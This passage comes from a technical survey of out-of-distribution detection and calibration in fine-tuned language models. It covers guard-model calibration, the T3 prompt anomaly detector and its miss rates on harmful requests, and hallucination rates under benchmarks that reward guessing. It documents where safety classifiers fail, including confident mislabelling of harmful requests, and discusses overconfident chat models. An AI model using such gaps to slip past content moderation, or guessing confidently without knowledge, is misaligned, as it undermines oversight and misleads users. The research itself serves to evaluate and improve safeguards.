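In one experiment, small recurrent networks, similar to LSTMs, were trained as usual and then for two more epochs with Wikipedia sentences as outliers. Averaged over ten unfamiliar datasets, MSP's AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7% for newsgroup topics, from 82.1% to 99.3% for question types and from 61.6% to 89.3% for film reviews. One of the unfamiliar datasets for the film-review networks was IMDB reviews, which is a background shift. On that dataset the AUROC rose from 54.3% to 85.9%, apparently with books from Project Gutenberg as the outliers. The lack of outliers in training was therefore one cause of poor detection in these networks. Because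 they contain no pretrained transformer, the experiment can't show how much this matters in BERT or RoBERTa.

Under background shift, the improvement comes with worse calibration if the classifier still labels the IMDB reviews correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues report that outlier exposure improves calibration, but they tested this only on images. Half of the test images belonged to no class, so any confidence in them was a mistake.

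Detection also depends on the choice of outliers. If they differ from the familiar text in an obvious way, such as formatting, the network can learn to rely on that difference and miss other kinds of unfamiliar text. Hendrycks and colleagues found that making the outliers more like the familiar text improved detection significantly. In their image experiments, real and varied outliers also worked better than synthetic ones.

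Synthetic outliers can nevertheless work for text. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, made theirs from the training texts. They masked the words with the highest attention scores, one at a time, until the text was farther from the classes than the familiar texts were. They trained RoBERTa-base with the margin loss, replacing the masks with random words during training and treating the resulting texts as one extra class in feature space.

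Their tests on SST-2, with Yelp reviews as the unfamiliar text, help separate the effects of the outliers and the margin loss. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 64.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, 90.2% with the margin loss alone and 92.8% with both. With the outliers and an even-split target instead of the margin loss, it was 85.7%. The outliers and the margin loss each help a great deal without the other, but their gains overlap. The even-split target applies to the head's probabilities, yet it improved a score that doesn't use the head, so it must have changed the features that the head takes as input.

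| Trained on | OOD texts | Ordinary | Margin loss | Margin loss and pseudo-outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp reviews | 93.5% | 60.2% | 36.8% |
| Yelp | SST-2 film reviews | 51.7% | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| News categories | unseen categories | 68.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| CLINC150, 50 examples per intent | unsupported requests | 17.6% | 13.9% | 12.1% |

The values are the share of unfamiliar texts that Mahalanobis distance missed. Detection improved far more on the two background shifts, in the first two rows, than on the two semantic shifts. MSP still missed 91.6% of the Yelp reviews even with both ingredients. Kim and colleagues also tested IMDB reviews with small edits that reverse the sentiment, and every method missed at least 92% of them. But an edited review is still a positive or negative film review, so a sentiment classifier has no obvious reason to reject it.

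### Updating only a few parameters

If fine-tuning harms detection by changing too many of the pretrained weights, training only a small fraction of the parameters should harm it less. *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to do this: LoRA, adapters (small extra modules inside each layer), and prefix-tuning (which adds trainable vectors in front of the text). The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters, to GPT-J, with 6 billion. All the unfamiliar texts were requests with unsupported intents, which is a semantic shift. The table gives the AUROC of the energy score.

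| Method | Parameters trained | CLINC150, smallest GPT-2 | CLINC150, GPT-J | BANKING77, smallest GPT-2 | BANKING77, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | head | 83.0% | 91.9% | 73.0% | 89.1% |
| LoRA | 0.1% | 95.0% | 97.8% | 91.2% | 95.8% |
| Adapters | 0.1% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| Prefix-tuning | 0.1% | 95.5% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 94.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 90.1% | 93.7% |

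Training only the head is clearly worst, so the model needs to adapt its features to recognise an unseen intent. But changing a thousandth of the parameters gives nearly all the benefit. On BANKING77, the three methods beat full fine-tuning by one or two points. Cho and colleagues conclude that the methods beat full fine-tuning when the model is large enough, but on BANKING77 they already do so with the smallest GPT-2, and on CLINC150 some results for GPT-J are above full fine-tuning and others below. Prefix-tuning was also unstable. On CLINC150 with GPT-Neo, another model in the series, it reached only about 90%, compared with 98.0% for full fine-tuning.

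The effect of model size again depends on the score. After training with LoRA on CLINC150, GPT-J beat the smallest GPT-2 by 3 points with the energy score but by 20 points with Mahalanobis distance. The small model's logits contained useful information that the distance between its last-token vectors did not capture.

These experiments don't test the explanation under background shift, where ordinary fine-tuning does the most harm. Cho and colleagues left that shift out, and so did the experiment that fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with LoRA. Training few parameters also doesn't guarantee a small change in the features, because a correction in every layer can change them a lot.

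### The remedies compared

In the table, the value before each arrow is for ordinary fine-tuning and the value after it is for the remedy. Percentages are shares of OOD texts missed, unless otherwise noted, and "not tested" means none of these experiments covered the combination. Starting values differ because the experiments used different models and datasets.

| Remedy | Calibration on text | Background shift | Semantic shift |
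|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | better on familiar text, mixed under shift | MSP unchanged with two classes | MSP: 56.9% → 54.3% |
| Label smoothing | worse on familiar text, usually better under shift | more false alarms than focal loss | not tested |
| Focal loss | better | fewest false alarms of five losses, but still many | not tested |
| Ensemble of five | slightly better | MSP: 88.9% → 88.4% | MSP: 56.9% → 48.8% |
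| Supervised contrastive loss | not tested | Mahalanobis: 81.0% → 82.6% | Mahalanobis: 33.9% → 38.2% |
| Margin loss | not tested | Mahalanobis: 81.0% → 51.7% | Mahalanobis: 33.9% → 37.6% |
| Margin loss and pseudo-outliers | not tested | Mahalanobis, SST-2 and Yelp: 93.5% → 36.8% | Mahalanobis, news: 68.7% → 65.5% |
| Outlier exposure (small recurrent networks) | not tested | MSP, AUROC: 54.3% → 85.9% | not tested |
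| LoRA, 0.1% of parameters (GPT-J) | not tested | not tested | energy, AUROC on BANKING77: 93.7% → 95.8% |

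## Evidence from safety classifiers and chat models in use

Most of the experiments so far tested classifiers that researchers had trained for the purpose, using film reviews, newsgroup posts and short requests. People already rely on other fine-tuned models, such as guard models and the detectors that mistake formal essays for AI-written text. A guard model is a classifier that labels a user's request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, as safe or unsafe. Its developers can't collect every kind of text that users will send, so it regularly has to label text from unfamiliar sources.

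### Guard models on text from other sources

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the ECE of nine guard models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 12 public datasets. Each model generates its label as text, and its confidence comes from a softmax over the logits of the two label tokens, such as "safe" and "unsafe". As in other calibration studies, every text has a correct label, so the results concern background shift and new kinds of harm.

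Average ECE on requests ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for Llama Guard, Meta's first guard model. On replies it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. ECE also varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on one set of requests and 68.1% on HarmBench. All 239 HarmBench requests are harmful, and Llama Guard's confidence is usually above 90%, so it almost certainly classified most of them as safe with high confidence. Some of these errors may come from different definitions of harm. HarmBench labels copyright violations as harmful, so a guard model whose policy doesn't cover copyright would be marked wrong for following that policy.

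Five of the guard models can be tested on data from the same project as their training data. The table compares their ECE on that data with their average ECE on the other datasets.

| Guard model | Texts | Own source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | requests | 19.7% | 13.6% |
| WildGuard, 7B | replies | 15.9% | 19.8% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive, 7B | requests | 16.4% | 23.7% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive, 7B | requests | 22.6% | 21.8% |
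| HarmBench classifier, Llama 2 13B | replies | 15.1% | 32.3% |
| HarmBench classifier, Mistral 7B | replies | 13.1% | 19.4% |

In four of the six rows, the guard models' calibration is worse on other sources than on their own. But it is already poor on their own sources, so unfamiliar text can't be the only cause. The comparison is rough because the datasets also differ in difficulty and in their share of harmful texts.

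The 13-billion-parameter classifier has the highest average ECE on replies, but it differs from the 7-billion-parameter HarmBench classifier in its base model as well as its size. The three generations of Llama Guard are more informative because they are almost the same size (7, 8 and 8 billion parameters). Their average ECE on requests fell from 28.5% to 22.9% and then 16.1%, so something other than size must explain the improvement. On replies, their average ECE rose slightly, from 22.7% to 24.0%.

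The paper's abstract describes current guard models as overconfident. Its detailed results show overconfidence in six of the nine models, but not in the two Aegis models or MD-Judge, which had the lowest ECE on replies. All three have about 7 billion parameters, so fine-tuned models of this size are not always overconfident.

Liu, Huang and colleagues also gave the guard models a single space as a request. WildGuard gave it a 99.5% probability of being safe, while Aegis-Guard Defensive gave it a 70.6% probability of being unsafe. When the request was the single word "unsafe", Llama Guard's probability of "unsafe" rose from 24.5% to 81.8%. The word alone is not a harmful request, so this result resembles the confident labels that Feng and colleagues got from one-word hypotheses.

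Rescaling the probabilities helped little. A temperature chosen on one dataset, XSTest, reduced Llama Guard's average ECE on requests from 28.5% to 26.3% and changed the other five models' averages by less than one percentage point. It raised MD-Judge's ECE on replies from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Another method, contextual calibration, needs no labelled examples from the new source. It divides each label's probability by the probability that the model gives that label for a blank input. Llama Guard 2 gives a blank request 98.9% for "safe" and 1.1% for "unsafe". If it gives a real request 95% and 5%, the divisions produce 0.96 and 4.5, which become 17% and 83% after rescaling, so the label changes to "unsafe". The method slightly reduced average ECE on requests for five of six guard models but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

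### Flagging whatever departs from acceptable prompts

A guard model learns from examples of harmful text, so it may miss kinds of harm that are absent from its training data. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) instead treats safety as out-of-distribution detection. Their system, T3, learns only from acceptable prompts and flags any prompt that differs too much from them.

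T3 converts each prompt into vectors with three frozen embedding models, each with less than a billion parameters. Around each of $m$ acceptable reference prompts $x_i$, it draws a ball $B_k(x_i)$ just large enough to contain that prompt's $k$ nearest neighbours among the reference prompts. It draws a similar ball $B_k(y)$ around each new prompt $y$, using the other new prompts as neighbours. It then computes

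$$\mathrm{density}(y) = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\bigl[y \in B_k(x_i)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{recall}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\bigl[x_i \in B_k(y)\bigr].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Two further features, precision and coverage, record only whether density and recall are above zero. If $k$ is 5 and there are as many new prompts as reference prompts, a familiar prompt lies, on average, inside five reference balls and has five reference prompts inside its own ball. For a very unfamiliar prompt, both counts may be zero. The three embedding models produce 12 features in all, and a standard anomaly detector, either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), learns which combinations are normal.

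The main tests used about 40,000 reference prompts from public instruction datasets. The table gives results for the SVM version, the Perspective API (a commercial toxicity filter) and DuoGuard (a guard model with 0.5 billion parameters). "Missed" is the share of harmful texts accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of safe prompts.

| Harmful texts | T3, missed | T3, AUROC | Perspective, AUROC | DuoGuard, AUROC |
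|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 89.5% |
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0% | 99.4% | 92.1% | 82.7% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 87.9% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 82.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 81.0% | 72.5% | 80.1% |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 68.0% | 75.9% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
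| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 87.6% | 60.8% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| XSTest (harmful requests) | 87.6% | 58.0% | 79.3% | 84.2% |

T3 detects offensive posts very well but misses most of the harmful requests in four of the five sets. The offensive posts come from social media and differ from the reference prompts in genre as well as content, whereas harmful requests to a chatbot have the same form as acceptable ones. BeaverTails is especially hard because some of its prompts come from HH-RLHF, which *Trust the Typical* also lists among the sources of its reference prompts.

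The same problem affects the results across subjects and languages. T3 reached an AUROC above 99% on harmful prompts about code and human resources, and between 97.7% and 98.2% on toxic text in 14 languages. DuoGuard's AUROC on the same languages ranged from 82.5% for Russian to 99.3% for French. But the safe texts in these tests came from T3's general pool of acceptable prompts, not from the same sources as the harmful ones, so a detector could also flag every harmless question about code without lowering its score.

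### The cost in false alarms

*Trust the Typical* reports that its detector, T3, raises up to 40 times fewer false alarms than specialised safety models. The paper defines its error rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the system catches 95% of harmful ones, but its numbers fit the reverse definition, which is the share of harmful prompts missed when the system accepts 95% of safe ones. In one test with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts, the reported rate is 22.17%, which matches 133 of the harmful prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. The reported figures therefore measure how many harmful prompts T3 misses, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%.

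When harmful requests are rare, a false-alarm rate of 5% can mean that most flagged requests are safe. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and T3 misses 22% of them, as in that test. It would flag 78 harmful requests and about 5,000 safe ones, so only 1.5% of the flagged requests would be harmful. An operator could send the flagged requests to a slower check, but refusing them all would annoy many users.

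The detector could reject more than 5% of harmless prompts in real use, because the 5% applies only to safe prompts like those in the reference set. The test used OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that chatbots often refuse. Ganguly and colleagues put 3,500 of these prompts in the reference set and tested on 1,500 others, so the reference set already contained similar difficult prompts. Testing a detector trained on ordinary instructions would show how often it rejects harmless requests just because they are unusual.

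T3's scores may also depend on which prompts arrive together. Two of its features, recall and coverage, use a new prompt's neighbours among the other new prompts, and a benchmark contains many toxic texts of the same type. In a test on four datasets, the full system missed at most 1.6% of harmful texts, while a version without recall and coverage missed 21% to 35%. A single toxic request among thousands of ordinary ones may therefore be harder to detect than the benchmark results suggest.

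### Does size explain the guard models' errors?

*Trust the Typical* also compares three safety classifiers on six toxicity datasets. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, had a lower AUROC than the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on all six, and DuoGuard, the smallest of the three, beat both. These results do not show that larger models are worse at recognising unfamiliar text, because AUROC here measures how well the models separate harmful from safe text. The two Llama Guard models also differ in generation as well as size.

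The scoring method also made a large difference. Ganguly and colleagues gave each Llama Guard label a fixed score, which discards the model's confidence. When they used the logits of the 1-billion-parameter model instead, its AUROC on Civil Comments rose from 57.1% to 73.9%. They report no logit-based result for the 12-billion-parameter model, so its reported AUROC may understate how well it ranked texts.

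Larger embedding models didn't clearly help or harm T3. On the six toxicity datasets, the SVM version had an AUROC of 88% to 95% with a 4-billion-parameter embedding model and 90% to 95% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The original combination of three smaller models did better than either, at 96% to 99%.

### How preference training changes confidence

A chat model starts as a pretrained language model that predicts the next token. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss, which encourages accurate probabilities because the average loss is lowest when they match how often each token actually follows. Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers to instructions, and usually on human preferences. In preference training, people compare answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds they prefer.

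A common form of preference training maximises a reward $r$ while penalising departures from the earlier model $p_{\text{ref}}$. With a constant $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

$$p_{\text{chat}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the earlier model gives answer A to an exam question 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and on questions like this one its favoured answer is right 60% of the time. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The model still favours A, but it is now overconfident, because the probability of A has risen to 92% while the favoured answer is still right only 60% of the time.

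The same mechanism can affect confidence expressed in words. If people prefer assured answers to hesitant ones, preference training makes assured answers more likely, whether or not they are correct. The training should discourage overconfidence if people reward appropriate doubt instead.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The pretrained model had an expected calibration error of 0.7%, compared with 7.4% after the later stages of training. Both versions answered the same questions, so unfamiliar text can't explain the change. This is good evidence that further training can damage calibration, but it concerns only one model and doesn't separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference training.

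OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that wrong answers begin in pretraining, before any preference training, because the pretraining objective leads to errors even when the training text contains none. Producing a valid answer is in some sense harder than judging whether a proposed answer is valid, so a model that can't reliably make this judgement will sometimes produce invalid answers. A model could avoid errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would be useless.

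Scoring rules affect how often a model guesses when it is unsure. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, answering with a chance $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when $p$ is above 50%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks use the first kind of rule and so reinforce overconfidence during post-training.

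### How often current chat models guess

*AA-Omniscience* introduced a test that penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, runs it. According to the firm's *AA-Omniscience* page, the original version has 6,000 factual questions in six domains, which an AI agent wrote from authoritative sources. Models must answer without search tools or supporting documents.

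The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model can give fewer wrong answers than another and still have a higher rate. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20 has a rate of 50%. A model that gets 80 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 5 has a rate of 75%.

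The table gives rates from autumn 2026. "Effort" is the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. The 59% comes from the firm's November post on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the 50% and 11% come from its October post on Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
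| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | Liquid AI | not stated | 8% |

Leading models therefore differ greatly in how often they guess. A model with 1.7 billion parameters has nearly as low a rate as the best Gemini models, so a model's size doesn't determine how often it guesses. A low rate is also weak evidence of knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

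The rate alone doesn't show how well a model balances right and wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. About 12% of its answers were therefore wrong, so it guessed on roughly 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

The rate can change a great deal between generations of a developer's models. The Decoder reported 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, the same as for two older Gemini models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with a modest gain in accuracy. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't establish that the newer model guesses more. But a fall from 88% to 4% between Gemini generations is too large to attribute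 to the change in questions alone.

Rates from different tests aren't comparable either. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and later as 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model, so the two tests evidently measure different things under the same name.

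### Missing knowledge and unfamiliar input

A high guess rate is a form of overconfidence, but it doesn't show that a model fails to recognise unfamiliar text. A short factual question in standard English about an obscure court ruling can be a familiar kind of input even when the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. A model may also correctly interpret a question written in a strange mixture of dialect and abbreviations. *AA-Omniscience* tests for missing knowledge and doesn't compare familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question.

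It also records only whether the model answered, so the guess rate describes a single threshold, unlike an AUROC. Training and instructions can shift that threshold. Gemini 4 might be better than Gemini 3 at distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't, or it might just decline more readily. Comparing each model's confidence on the questions it gets right and wrong would help to settle this.

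Outside researchers can't isolate the effects of fine-tuning or size in most commercial chat models. Developers rarely publish parameter counts or training data, so researchers can't tell which inputs resemble the fine-tuning examples. Developers also seldom release the pretrained version, which rules out the before-and-after comparisons that Uppaal and colleagues made with RoBERTa. Open guard models make such tests more practical because researchers can read their logits and often obtain the base model, but Liu, Huang and colleagues compared guard models with one another and not with their base models.
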